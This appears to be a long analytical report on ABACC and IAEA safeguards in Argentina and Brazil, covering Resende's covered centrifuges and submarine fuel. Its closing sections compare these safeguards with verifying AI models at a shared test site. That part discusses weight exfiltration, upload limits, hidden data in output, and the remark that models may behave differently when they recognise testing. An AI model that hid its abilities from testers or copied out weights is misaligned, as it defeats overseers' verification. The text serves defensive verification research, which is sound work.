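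In 2008 Peixoto listed a camera system shared by ABACC and the IAEA at Atucha I and Angra 2. At Atucha I the agencies also shared radiation monitors that track fuel as it leaves the reactor, and a neutron counter for used fuel. At both Angra reactors they shared a fork-shaped detector that fits around a used fuel assembly and measures its radiation. The measurements can reveal whether an object in the storage pond is used fuel or a dummy, and the cameras help show whether anyone has removed a real assembly.

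The operators of both stations have begun moving used fuel from ponds into dry storage, where heavy containers make it difficult to measure again. Inspectors therefore need to verify what goes into each container and then keep it under seal or surveillance. By 2021 the two agencies had agreed or were discussing procedures for two such stores, including the transfers. Before the fuel moved, they could settle which measurements both would accept and what to do if a camera failed during a transfer. If they disagreed about a container after it was closed, one of them might have to ask the operator to reopen it.

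The agencies share software as well as cameras. According to ABACC, the IAEA adopted its Joint Records Audit System in 2004 for joint audits of plants' accounts. ABACC later developed a replacement, which the two agencies now use together. With a common program, inspectors from both agencies can go through a plant's ledger together, so the operator has to produce the records only once.

The IAEA has more reason to be wary of the software than of a camera. ABACC wrote it, and an error in the code, accidental or deliberate, could hide the same false entry from both teams. A digital signature would not help, because it only confirms that ABACC supplied the program. But the IAEA could run the program on an invented ledger containing known errors and check whether it finds them all. It can also compare the program's results with the accounts it compiles from ABACC's monthly reports. These checks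 make it reasonable for the IAEA to use the program, though only a physical measurement would reveal a mistake that appeared in both the ledger and the monthly reports.

### Whether these safeguards are enough

The IAEA disagrees with Argentina and Brazil about undeclared material much more than it disagrees with ABACC about how to inspect declared material. The main issue is the Additional Protocol, which a state adds to its existing safeguards agreement. The protocol requires the state to tell the IAEA more about its nuclear industry, including activities that involve no uranium or plutonium, such as making centrifuge parts. It also lets IAEA inspectors visit more places at short notice to check for undeclared work.

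The Quadripartite Agreement gives the IAEA only limited means of finding what a country has hidden. On a routine visit, the IAEA may go only to agreed points in a plant and examine its records. If it considers its information inadequate, it can request a special inspection elsewhere, but it must first consult ABACC and the government concerned and get their agreement to the wider access. If they refuse, the IAEA's Board of Governors can demand urgent action. The IAEA therefore needs grounds for suspicion before it can look in an unexpected place, whereas an Additional Protocol would make such visits more routine.

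Brazil's objection is partly about fairness. Under its 2008 National Defence Strategy, Brazil would accept no additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on their own disarmament. Brazil also wants to protect its centrifuge designs and its programme to build a nuclear-powered submarine. The Quadripartite Agreement provides special procedures for the submarine's fuel.

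Argentina appears to have objected less to the Additional Protocol itself than to accepting it without Brazil. A protocol in Argentina alone would give the IAEA wider access there than in Brazil, upsetting the equality on which ABACC depends. Argentina could probably still sign one, since this need not change the Quadripartite Agreement, and so would not need the approval of all four parties. But it would give up its common position with Brazil, and might gain little if it could already buy the technology it wanted.

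In June 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on selling enrichment and reprocessing technology and made an Additional Protocol a condition of sale. It accepted a regional system of accounting and control, such as ABACC, as an alternative, which gave both countries a reason to delay adopting a Protocol. A Brazilian defence document in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of government policies, presents this alternative as recognition that the Quadripartite Agreement offers guarantees equivalent "in political terms" to those of an Additional Protocol.

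The suppliers accepted the regional system "pending" an Additional Protocol, which suggests that it was a temporary substitute. They were deciding whom their members could sell to, and had not found that ABACC and the IAEA could detect a secret plant in Argentina or Brazil as well as inspectors with an Additional Protocol could. Having a second agency check the same declared uranium can increase certainty about that uranium, but it adds much less to the chance of finding an undeclared plant.

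Supporters of the existing arrangement could reply that Argentina and Brazil have unusually good reasons to watch each other. Engineers in the two industries know one another, and each government might hear rumours of a secret project sooner than an official in Vienna. This advantage comes from the countries' relationship and their intelligence services, and it doesn't give ABACC's inspectors a way to follow up such a rumour on the ground.

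In 2021 Rafael Grossi, the Argentine diplomat who heads the IAEA, argued that larger nuclear programmes needed safeguards to match. Marzo and colleagues report that over ABACC's first thirty years the uranium under its control tripled and the plutonium rose fivefold, while its permanent staff stayed the same size. Much of the plutonium was probably in used reactor fuel, where it builds up as a reactor runs.

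A nuclear programme's growth is by itself a better argument for more inspectors and cameras than for an Additional Protocol, because the extra material is declared. But a larger programme also trains more centrifuge engineers and makes more centrifuge parts, which could make a hidden plant easier to staff and equip. The Quadripartite Agreement gives the IAEA little information about those engineers or parts. This strengthens Grossi's argument, and on this point the case for the Additional Protocol seems stronger than the case against it, though it doesn't answer Brazil's complaint about the nuclear powers.

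Both sides could find support in events of 2026. In March Brazil joined an international pledge to triple the world's nuclear energy capacity by 2050, according to Brasil 247's *Brasil adere a iniciativa para triplicar energia nuclear até 2050*. The pledge shows that the government wants the industry to grow, though it doesn't commit Brazil to triple its own capacity, and nuclear power still produces only about 3% of the country's electricity. In November Grossi described the inspection terms of a planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia as "very satisfactory", even though they did not include an Additional Protocol. According to Petronotícias' *Agência atômica aprova acordo nuclear entre Estados Unidos e Arábia Saudita*, inspectors could arrive with two hours' notice, but only at nuclear facilities. Argentina and Brazil could cite this as evidence that the IAEA accepts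 alternatives to the protocol, though it would be weak evidence that those alternatives can find secret sites.

Neither country is known to have an Additional Protocol in force, and it is unclear whether either government reconsidered its position in 2026. Argentina may be more likely than Brazil to sign one, because the United States has wanted it to and President Milei's government has sought closer nuclear cooperation with Washington. But Argentina would still have to decide how much it valued acting together with Brazil.

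### Why an outside inspector mattered

Friendship between Argentina and Brazil could make other governments more suspicious, since each country's inspectors might overlook the other's violations. ABACC could not settle this doubt alone, because the two governments owned it.

The IAEA was more convincing because Argentina and Brazil could not control its conclusions. They can object to particular inspectors, but the IAEA's Board can take up repeated refusals that impede inspections. If the Board finds that the IAEA cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, it can report this to the United Nations Security Council. Argentina and Brazil may be able to block a finding in ABACC's Commission, but they do not have the votes to do so on the IAEA's 35-country Board.

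The Quadripartite Agreement also has a procedure for settling disputes, which the treaty between Argentina and Brazil lacks. If negotiation fails, any party can take most disagreements to a tribunal of five arbitrators. The two countries and ABACC together choose two, the IAEA chooses two, and those four elect a chairman. If they cannot agree on one, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Three votes are enough for a binding decision, so unlike ABACC's Commission, the tribunal can't end in a tie between the two sides. The tribunal cannot overturn a finding by the IAEA's Board that the IAEA is unable to verify peaceful use.

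ABACC and the IAEA share cameras, software and many samples, and the IAEA receives much of its information through ABACC. The IAEA still makes some of its own measurements and can publish an unfavourable conclusion about Argentina or Brazil without ABACC's consent. Two states that tested each other's AI models might also need an outside inspector that could disagree with their own inspectors if they wanted third countries to believe the results.

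The agreement also spared Argentina and Brazil from negotiating separate inspection arrangements when they joined wider treaties. Brazil and the IAEA confirmed in letters exchanged in 1999 that the agreement met Brazil's inspection obligations under the NPT and the Treaty of Tlatelolco (IAEA, *Agreement of 13 December 1991 between the Republic of Argentina*, 2000). The IAEA lists a similar exchange with Argentina from 1997.

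The 1999 letters with Brazil also corrected a weakness in the Quadripartite Agreement, which was originally to last only as long as Argentina and Brazil remained in the treaty that created ABACC. If they had quarrelled and ended that treaty, IAEA inspections could have ended along with ABACC's. Under the letters, the agreement continues to apply to Brazil as long as it belongs to any one of the three treaties, so Brazil could leave ABACC and still have to admit the IAEA.

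## Inspecting plants that hold secrets

In 2004 Brazil and the IAEA argued for most of a year over how much of a new uranium enrichment plant at Resende inspectors needed to see. Brazil had declared the plant and agreed to let inspectors measure its uranium, but it kept parts of the centrifuges behind panels. The two sides settled on a form of managed access, in which the host arranges a visit so that inspectors can check an agreed fact without seeing protected information.

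### The panels at Resende

INB, the state fuel company, signed a contract with the navy in 2000 to build the Resende plant around centrifuges the navy had designed, according to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, which leaves the gas at the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. To enrich it further, engineers connect many centrifuges in a "cascade" and pass the gas from one to the next. Resende's first module had four cascades, and INB planned four modules.

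Brazil said its commercial advantage lay in the bearings, which hold the spinning part of the centrifuge in place. Its design used two magnetic bearings instead of one, and officials did not want competitors to copy it. Brazil hoped to sell enriched uranium abroad, and its science minister seemed to be counting on centrifuges more efficient than Russia's. Squassoni and Fite point out that the secrecy also prevented outsiders from checking how efficient Brazil's centrifuges were.

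Brazil had followed the same practice on a smaller scale at Aramar, the navy's nuclear centre in Iperó. It kept the centrifuges there covered, and inspectors relied on measuring the uranium that went in and came out. *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle*, by the Wisconsin Project, a US group that tracks the spread of weapons technology, says Aramar's pilot plant had so few centrifuges that the amount of uranium unaccounted for was fairly small. The amount could be considerable at Resende.

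The IAEA wanted a better view of the centrifuges to make sure that nobody was diverting uranium, according to Arms Control Today's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005). An inspector looking round the hall could see whether a pipe led somewhere it shouldn't, or whether staff had reconnected the cascades to enrich uranium beyond the declared level. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a US think tank, counted ten other centrifuge plants that the IAEA was already inspecting. Brazil reportedly worried that it would have only two hours to cover the sensitive parts before inspectors entered the hall, which would explain why it preferred covers that stayed in place.

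When inspectors arrived in April 2004, Brazil barred them from viewing many centrifuge components. Arms Control Today reported that Brazil restricted them to the area around the plant and to monitoring uranium as it arrived and left.

The timing, in 2004, was very bad for Brazil. The Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan had just admitted to supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Inspectors were uncovering Iran's secret enrichment programme, and in February President George W. Bush had called for steps to stop more countries from acquiring enrichment plants. Brazil was soon compared with Iran. *Foreign Ministry releases note uranium plant and refutes comparison rogue states* (Agência Brasil, 2004) reports that Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the comparison and stressed that the country had complied with ABACC's and the IAEA's safeguards since 1994. This was a fair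 answer to the comparison, but compliance at older plants could not give inspectors the evidence they needed about a new one.

At a press conference in October, with the US secretary of state beside him, the foreign minister, Celso Amorim, repeated that Brazil had nothing to hide. He also said that Brazil would delay signing an Additional Protocol because it did not want to reveal its technological advances yet (Agência Brasil's *Amorim* (2004)). Two weeks later, on 19 October, Brazil let IAEA inspectors view the pipes and valves of the centrifuges but still kept other components behind panels.

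Both sides had reasons to settle, since the dispute was delaying the plant's operation (Los Angeles Times, 2004) and the IAEA needed an inspection plan before the uranium arrived. Inspectors visited again from 16 to 18 November. Brazil's science minister then announced that the IAEA had verified the design and that the plant would start before the end of the year. An IAEA spokeswoman replied that the agency was still assessing how to inspect it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brazil, IAEA Reportedly Reach Pact*.

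Brazil and the IAEA reached a deal within days. MercoPress' *IAEA and Brazil agree on atomic inspection* (2004) describes a start-up period of six to eight months in which the plant would enrich only small amounts of uranium. Brazil inaugurated the plant on 6 May 2006, according to Morrison's *Brazil’s Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*.

Press accounts treated the dispute as one between Brazil and the IAEA, and there is little public record of what ABACC argued. But the Quadripartite Agreement gave ABACC a formal role. Brazil sends design information to the IAEA through ABACC, and all three must agree on the detailed arrangements for inspecting a plant. The agreement also lets the IAEA study especially sensitive designs at ABACC's offices or in Brazil, so Brazil doesn't have to send copies to Vienna.

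ABACC's role became clearer in December 2025, when it ran a five-day course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants for six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA. The course ended with practical work at Resende. INB and the navy's technology centre supplied some of the speakers (ABACC (2025)), so the organisations that own the secrets were helping to teach foreign inspectors how to check the plants.

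### Checking a process without seeing the machine

Inspectors can treat the centrifuge hall as a closed box. They measure all the uranium that enters and leaves, and check that no hidden pipe lets uranium bypass the measurement. If both checks succeed, the inspectors don't need to see the centrifuges. The Quadripartite Agreement encourages this approach by calling for instruments at "certain strategic points" to follow the flow of nuclear material.

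Take an invented plant that feeds 10,000 kg of natural uranium, containing 0.7% uranium-235, into a closed hall. The plant gets back 1,000 kg enriched to 4.3%, which is its product, and 9,000 kg depleted to 0.3%, which engineers call tails. If the hall holds the same amount of uranium at the end as at the start, two sums must work:

Uranium: 10,000 kg in = 1,000 kg + 9,000 kg out

Uranium-235: 70 kg in = 43 kg + 27 kg out

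Inspectors can check both sums by weighing the cylinders and measuring their enrichment. Neither depends on how many bearings a centrifuge has.

Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 10,000 kg of uranium and the operator secretly removes 100 kg of the enriched product. Only 9,900 kg then leaves through the measured outlets. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 0.2% when an enrichment plant balances its uranium accounts, which is 20 kg here. The loss is five times that, so inspectors should notice it.

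A more ambitious operator might rearrange some of the cascades and remove 10 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which contains 9 kg of uranium-235. The missing weight is only half the likely error, so an inspector who checked only weight would probably miss it. But if the product is unchanged, the tails will contain 18 kg of uranium-235 instead of 27 kg, and their enrichment will fall from 0.3% to 0.2%. The second sum will be short by 9 kg out of 70 kg, far more than measurement error could explain, so inspectors have to measure enrichment as well as weight.

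Neither sum would reveal a second, undeclared flow. The operator could bring in another 5,000 kg of natural uranium through a hidden pipe and take out the product and tails through others, and the declared uranium would still balance. To rule this out, inspectors trace the pipes to their ends during design visits and put seals or cameras on connections that should stay closed.

The panels were less of an obstacle in October 2004 than in April. In April, Brazil had offered to let inspectors check the flow of uranium but had given them no adequate way to look for a bypass. Once they could see the pipes and valves, they could do both. They did not need to see the bearings, because uranium does not flow through them.

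Inspectors can also test a plant's dust. An unnamed Brazilian diplomat told the press that inspectors were free to carry out sensitive tests on the surroundings of the centrifuges and on the uranium going in and coming out (*Brazil Shielding Uranium Facility*). Swipe samples might have picked up traces of highly enriched uranium. A clean sample is weaker evidence than a positive one, because careful staff may have left no dust where the inspectors looked.

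### What remained hidden

The full terms of the 2004 compromise are not public. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently keep the bearings covered in the first module but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for later ones. The new casings were probably meant to hide the bearings themselves, so that inspectors could look at the hall without panels in the way. The plan also called for extra seals, cameras or similar measures at the points where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades. IAEA officials were reportedly confident that this was enough.

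Under this arrangement, inspectors could compare the declared uranium going in with what came out and examine the visible pipework for a bypass. They could not examine the covered parts of the centrifuges, so they had less evidence about how well the machines worked and how much the plant could produce if Brazil misused it.

Critics thought this was a serious gap. During the negotiations, some estimated that Resende could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil vigorously denied. The Wisconsin Project expected the plant's capacity to grow to enough for dozens of bombs a year. By measuring the flow, inspectors can tell whether the plant is making bomb material now, but they learn little about how quickly it could do so if Brazil expelled them. Other governments would want to know how much time they had to respond.

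The Wisconsin Project also objected that inspectors who see only the input and output have to treat any difference as uranium caught somewhere in the equipment. In a large plant, a thief might hide stolen uranium in that difference. This is a sound reason to inspect a large plant more closely than a pilot plant. However, centrifuges work with gas at very low pressure, so at any moment they contain little uranium compared with what passes through them in a year. An operator would therefore have trouble blaming a large loss on the equipment.

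Some critics did not believe the commercial explanation. The Wisconsin Project doubted that Brazil feared a leak from the IAEA and suspected that Brazil was hiding where the centrifuges came from. In December 1996 Brazil arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, who had worked for a German company that developed centrifuges for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. Squassoni and Fite mention persistent rumours that Brazil had covertly obtained a Urenco design or one from Pakistan. Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian.

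The rumours would matter even if inspectors could account for every kilogram of uranium, because governments were trying to trace who had sold centrifuge designs to whom. But a machine's origin does not show what its owner does with the uranium. A plant could pass every safeguards test or make material for a bomb whether its design was copied or original.

The worry about precedent is harder to answer. If Brazil could cover its centrifuges, other governments, including some with worse intentions, could ask for the same treatment. Squassoni and Fite thought Brazil's secrecy undercut the spirit of its commitments because it recalled the years when Brazil and Argentina resisted inspection to hide military work.

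Brazil's defenders could answer that its request was limited. The diplomat who spoke to the press argued that visual access was "not indispensable", since inspectors could test the uranium on both sides of the machines. The Quadripartite Agreement also requires the IAEA to protect technological secrets and to ask for no more information than its work requires. Despite their criticism, Squassoni and Fite saw no evidence or reason to question Brazil's basic commitment to remaining without nuclear weapons.

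Brazil's defenders have the better argument about the declared uranium, provided that inspectors can check the pipes as thoroughly as the measurements, but the critics have the better argument about capacity and precedent. Under a cautious precedent, a government could cover only a part that it can name and that does not affect the flow, and its next design would have to make the cover unnecessary. The reported compromise came close to this. A government that cited Resende as permission to close the whole hall would be asking for what Brazil sought in April and did not get.

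### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil's planned nuclear-powered submarine is a harder problem, because its reactor will carry uranium out of inspectors' reach for long periods. The treaty that created ABACC allows nuclear propulsion, and the submarine is meant to carry only conventional torpedoes.

Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement sets special procedures for the fuel. In the Centre for International Law's text, it covers nuclear material used to propel or operate "any vehicle, including submarines and prototypes". Argentina could use the article too. The country must tell the IAEA, through ABACC, what it plans to do and confirm that it will not use the material for nuclear explosives while the procedures apply. It must then agree with the IAEA on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when the procedures start and end.

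The special procedures apply only while the material is used for propulsion. Ordinary safeguards resume as soon as it goes back into another nuclear activity, such as reprocessing. Throughout, the IAEA must know the total quantity and composition of the material and be told of any exports.

Article 13 also limits the arrangement to matters such as timing, procedures and reports, and bars it from involving "any approval or classified knowledge" of the military activity. Brazil can therefore argue that the IAEA has no right to the reactor's secrets. The IAEA can reply that it still has to verify that nobody has diverted the fuel, and that a report from the navy is not verification. The article leaves the negotiators to work out how to satisfy both demands.

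Brazil asked to start talks in December 2021 and sent its proposal in May 2022, according to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2023). ABACC took part from the first meeting. The negotiators visited the relevant plants in October 2022, and in November the IAEA presented its own outline, adapted to protect information Brazil considered sensitive. In May 2023 the IAEA reminded Brazil, in a letter to ABACC, that it was required to provide early design information on the planned facilities, and the first information arrived 16 days later.

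Brazil's navy told the newspaper Estadão in 2023 that it accepted inspections but wanted to keep data on the submarine's operational capability secret. The article, *Brasil não abre mão de sigilo de reator de submarino*, reported that the IAEA wanted to inspect the reactor as it would a civilian plant, which Brazil opposed.

Work on the land-based prototype reactor has gone further than the legal talks. The navy is assembling it at Iperó to test the design before putting a reactor in a hull. The IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) reports that Brazil supplied updated design information for the prototype in September 2024. That same month, the IAEA, ABACC and Brazil tested a procedure they had developed for checking the building against its design while protecting sensitive information. Inspectors can do this most easily during construction, before walls and shielding cover the pipes.

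After press reports in March 2024 that France would keep helping Brazil with the submarine, the IAEA also asked the French government for information. France replied that its cooperation since 2008 concerned the conventional components. Because France has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA can learn a little about Brazil, which has none, though only about the foreign help Brazil receives.

Japan told the IAEA's Board in November 2025 that the talks had accelerated and that inspectors were checking the design regularly, and it encouraged all countries to accept an Additional Protocol (Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna, 2025). Alexandre Rabello de Faria, the Brazilian admiral in charge of the navy's nuclear work, rejected the protocol in a March 2026 interview, saying that Brazil could not agree to anything that compromised its defence. Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino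 nuclear nem ceder à pressão* (2026), which carries the interview, adds that the talks had no deadline.

In November 2026, Brazil, Australia and South Korea were all still in talks about nuclear-powered submarines, and no country had yet concluded an arrangement of this kind, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Work on Brazil's submarine is moving ahead. On 1 December 2026, Jornal do Comércio's *Licença permite construção de casco de pressão do primeiro submarino de propulsão* reported a licence to build its pressure hull, the strong inner shell that keeps out the sea.

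Rabello expects the navy to start building the hull in 2027 and launch the submarine in 2037, after earlier target dates of 2024 and 2033. The negotiators may have less time than that, because the navy aims to have the prototype reactor running within about five years and Article 13 covers prototypes as well as submarines. Unless Brazil runs the prototype under ordinary safeguards, it will need an arrangement by about 2031.

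When the talks end, the IAEA's director general will send the arrangement to the Board "for appropriate action". Governments may disagree about what the Board can do with it, since Article 13 rules out approval of the activity itself. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna supports sending the arrangement to the Board but opposes parallel processes, which it says would expose the IAEA's technical work to political influence. Australia is negotiating over its own submarines, so it has an interest in keeping other governments out of the details.

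Counting uranium is also more complicated on a submarine than at Resende. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in June 2026 that the task is to make sure a submarine returns to harbour with the same amount of uranium it left with (The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's nuclear-powered submarine program poses no proliferation concerns*). He was speaking of South Korea, but Brazil's negotiators face the same task. Strictly, the amount will change, because a reactor consumes uranium-235 as it runs.

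Suppose a submarine leaves port with 100 kg of uranium-235 in its reactor, and inspectors later find 88 kg in the used fuel. A reactor consumes about 1.2 grams of uranium-235 to produce a megawatt of heat for a day. If this one averaged 10 megawatts over 1,000 days, it would have used about 12 kg, which would account for the difference. To confirm that, the inspectors would need to know at what power and for how long the reactor had run, which is the kind of operating data the navy wants to protect.

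Inspectors could get round this by counting the fuel as sealed items. They would identify each fuel assembly before loading, seal the reactor, and check the seal and the assemblies when the submarine came back. They could then confirm that nobody had opened the reactor, without measuring how much uranium it had burned. The method works only if the reactor stays closed between refuellings and the seal survives months at sea. The navy would also have to let inspectors near the reactor in port, and the public reports do not show whether Brazil would agree.

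InDepthNews warned that the Australian and Brazilian programmes could encourage South Korea, Japan and others to build nuclear submarines. South Korea held its first technical consultation with the IAEA in October 2026, although American approval and a threat from North Korea also contributed to its plans. Whichever country finishes first will probably set the starting point for the others, so a gap that seems tolerable in Brazil's case could reappear in a country the IAEA has more reason to suspect.

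### When managed access works

The method requires a flow that inspectors can measure. Uranium suits it well because it has weight and cannot be duplicated, so a kilogram that leaves by one route is missing from another. It is much less certain that a computer running an AI model has any comparable flow. Even for uranium, the parties have to agree beforehand on what counts as a discrepancy. If Brazil and the IAEA had accepted the panels without agreeing on how to measure the tails, a drop in their enrichment could have gone unnoticed.

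The protected area also needs few openings. Suppose each monitored opening has a 99% chance of an unbroken camera record over a year, and failures are independent. A hall with six openings then has about a 94% chance of a complete record. With 60 openings the chance falls to about 55%, and inspectors would spend much of their time investigating ordinary faults. An operator who wants to keep outsiders away from the machines can help by routing uranium through as few points as possible and leaving the surrounding pipes in view.

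The host must also be able to hide its secret without hiding what inspectors need to verify. Brazil could hide the shape of a bearing with little effect on the inspectors' work, because they would learn almost nothing from it about where the uranium went. But they may need to know how much energy a submarine reactor has produced to explain why its fuel contains less uranium-235 than before. In that case, the two sides have to find another fact that gives similar assurance, such as an unbroken seal, or decide how much of the secret the host will reveal.

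Designers can sometimes make the separation easier. If a centrifuge's casing hides its bearings, the plant doesn't need a panel to hide them. If a reactor has an accessible place for a seal, the navy may not have to argue with inspectors over its operating records. Such changes are much easier to make before a plant is built. In February 2024, while the prototype reactor was still under construction, the IAEA held a workshop in Brazil on this subject for the submarine programme's regulators, designers and operators.

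## What changes when the guarded object is a computer running an AI model

An agency like ABACC could count, seal and film the computers in a test centre much as it does containers of uranium. The model running on them is harder to guard, because anyone with access can copy it. The table compares the two cases, assuming that two rival states want to test each other's most advanced models at a shared site.

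| Feature | Nuclear material | AI model on a computer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventories, seals, cameras, paired staff, records | Show whether anyone has moved or opened declared material | Can do the same for the machines | Carries over |
| Copying | A theft leaves a shortage | A copy leaves the original in place | Fails |
| Time | Inspectors aim to detect a theft within a month to a year | A thief can copy the weights in minutes | Fails without a limit on outgoing data |
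| Secrets | Inspectors can measure what enters and leaves a covered machine | The secret itself has to run on the shared machine | Carries over with changes |
| Expertise | A skilled inspector notices more | A skilled tester notices more but could also steal more | Carries over with changes |
| Ownership | Mostly state bodies | Mostly companies | Carries over with changes |
| Stakes | Both states gave up the weapon | Both states want the best models | Fails |
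| Ability to act | None | A model under test can take actions of its own | Fails |

### Counting and sealing the machines

The closest AI equivalent of ABACC's stocktaking is a hardware inventory. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 IAEA tools with possible AI versions. One is a confidential "hardware inventory report" covering every chip, memory and storage unit, network device and cooling system in a data centre. Krawec rates its feasibility as low, because no central body has the power to demand such reports. Two states that created an agency by treaty would remove that obstacle, at least for the machines at their own test site.

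Inspectors at a fuel plant worry mainly about something missing, but at a test site an undeclared object, such as a storage drive or a small radio transmitter, could be more dangerous. Harack and colleagues point out that such objects get harder to find as electronics shrink. To show that a data centre has no hidden connection, its operator has to convince the other side that none of the equipment inside can send a signal out, and that nobody can bring in anything that could.

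Seals and cameras need less adaptation. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately if they had access. The IAEA already does this kind of work on a large scale and verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes physical inspection as ready to use, but labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously.

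The cameras are a minor difficulty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that cameras built to the IAEA's standard are not commercially available. It suggests an ordinary security camera with a security chip and digital certificates, but could not establish whether that camera records the time and place in its footage. Two governments could probably commission a better camera for a single site.

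If a camera fails at a uranium store, inspectors can measure the material again, but at a test site they can't establish afterwards that nobody copied the model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require the operator to switch off a group of chips if the checks on them can't give enough assurance. Inspectors or other approved methods would then have to confirm that the chips stay off. A joint test site could adopt the same rule for any gap in its camera coverage.

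The IAEA's treatment of anomalies would also be useful. Its 2001 glossary lists refused access, a missing seal and signs of tampering as possible anomalies, so inspectors can raise them before they know whether any uranium is missing. This would matter even more for AI, because inspectors might never be able to prove that someone had copied the model.

ABACC's paired posts and record-keeping can also be used for a computer running an AI model. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Each state could hold its own copy of these records, as ABACC and the IAEA can with signed camera pictures.

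### Copying a model in 13 minutes

Inspectors can detect uranium theft by finding less material than the records show, but a thief can copy a model without removing anything. A site that starts and ends the year with one copy of a model will have balanced accounts even if a thief has made ten more.

Speed makes the problem worse. The IAEA's 2001 glossary sets target times for detecting the sudden removal of a significant quantity of nuclear material in countries without an Additional Protocol: one month for plutonium and highly enriched uranium that haven't been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in used fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. The 2022 edition describes performance targets for each state, but the IAEA still uses the time available for detection to plan how often it inspects.

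These targets roughly match the time needed to turn each material into bomb components, so governments could hope to learn of a theft before the thief had a weapon.

Take an invented model with 1 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, each stored in one byte. The file is 1,000 gigabytes, or 8 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, the transfer takes

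8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds

Copying the model over this connection would take about 13 minutes. In 30 days, the IAEA's shortest target for detecting diverted nuclear material, the connection could carry 3,240 copies. A real transfer might be slower, but even at a tenth of the speed it would take less than two and a half hours.

A thief with enough suitable chips could also start using the model almost at once, whereas making bomb components takes months. The research organisation RAND describes the weights as an AI company's "crown jewels" and says that anyone who took them could abuse them with almost no restraint. Discovering the copying a month later would be too late, so a joint site has to prevent it.

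Model weights are large files, so limiting how much data can leave the servers can make them harder to steal. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes capping the total, which could stop a thief from removing the weights even if the thief had complete control of the servers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, gives the example of a single wire that lets out 100 gigabytes a day. A hypothetical one-terabyte model would take ten days to leave through it. According to Rinberg and another group of co-authors, Anthropic has adopted upload limits of this kind.

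A test site has no customers, so it could set a much lower limit on outgoing data than a company, which has to allow for everything it sends its customers. If a test produces 10,000 answers of 2,000 words each, at about six bytes a word, the text comes to 120 megabytes. A limit of one gigabyte a day would easily allow this, but copying out the 1,000-gigabyte model would take 1,000 days. By then the model would probably be well behind the best ones. A thief who compressed each parameter to half a byte could finish in 500 days, with some loss of quality.

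Harack and colleagues warn that someone could hide stolen data in parts of the permitted output that look like noise, such as the last digits of timestamps. A limit on total output volume still works against this when the target is the model's weights, because the hidden data counts towards the limit.

A limit on the cable gives almost no protection to smaller secrets. The tester's questions might fill only a few megabytes. The key that decrypts the weights can be as short as 32 bytes, so if a thief had already copied the encrypted file on its way to the site, one short message could unlock it. The limit also doesn't stop a person from carrying data out of the building on a memory card, which can hold 1,000 gigabytes and be the size of a fingernail.

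### Secrets that have to run

At Resende, inspectors could measure the uranium entering and leaving the centrifuges while Brazil kept the bearings covered. In a joint test of an AI model, the secret is the model's weights, and the computer has to load them and compute with them to run the test. A panel around the computer would hide the hardware from view, but the weights would still be inside a machine that a rival helps to control.

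Measuring what goes in and out also reveals less than it does with uranium, because inspectors can't balance questions against answers as they balance the uranium entering a plant against the uranium leaving it. A model that can't explain how to attack a power grid might give the same reply as one that has learned to hide this ability. Dong notes that models may behave differently when they recognise that someone is testing them.

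The tester therefore needs evidence about which model is inside the box. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking that the tested code and weights match those the owner uses in training or deployment. Computers can do this with a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing even one parameter would change the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from it.

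A hash of the model file would work much like the serial number on a fuel assembly, and the two states could keep it in their records for years. But a match at the test site shows only that the machine loaded the file the owner declared. To check whether the owner uses the same file elsewhere, someone has to calculate a second hash in the owner's data centre, where the tester has much less control.

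A model's answers to a test can be secrets too. If a tester asks whether a model can write a new cyberattack, the most convincing proof is a working attack, which the tester would then possess. Harack and colleagues propose running automated evaluations inside a protected data centre and revealing only the results. This keeps the idea behind managed access, but uses encryption and a very small output instead of panels to protect secrets.

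An automated evaluation may not be enough if the two states disagree about what its result means. For that case, Harack and colleagues consider sending in human assessors, who could see the sensitive material but might have to live apart from most of society for a time afterwards. They think the most extreme version of this arrangement is unworkable in most situations, though states might keep it in reserve for a dispute that threatened an important agreement. To ease the restriction, assessors could see the most sensitive material early in their term and do less sensitive work for the rest of it. Harack and colleagues also mention signaling a result from an isolated facility with flags visible from far outside, which avoids an electronic connection.

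Much of the difficulty comes from the assessors' expertise. An ABACC inspector who knows enrichment plants is more likely to notice a pipe in the wrong place, and can do so without learning how the bearings work. Even if she saw the design, her country would need a factory and probably years of work to use it.

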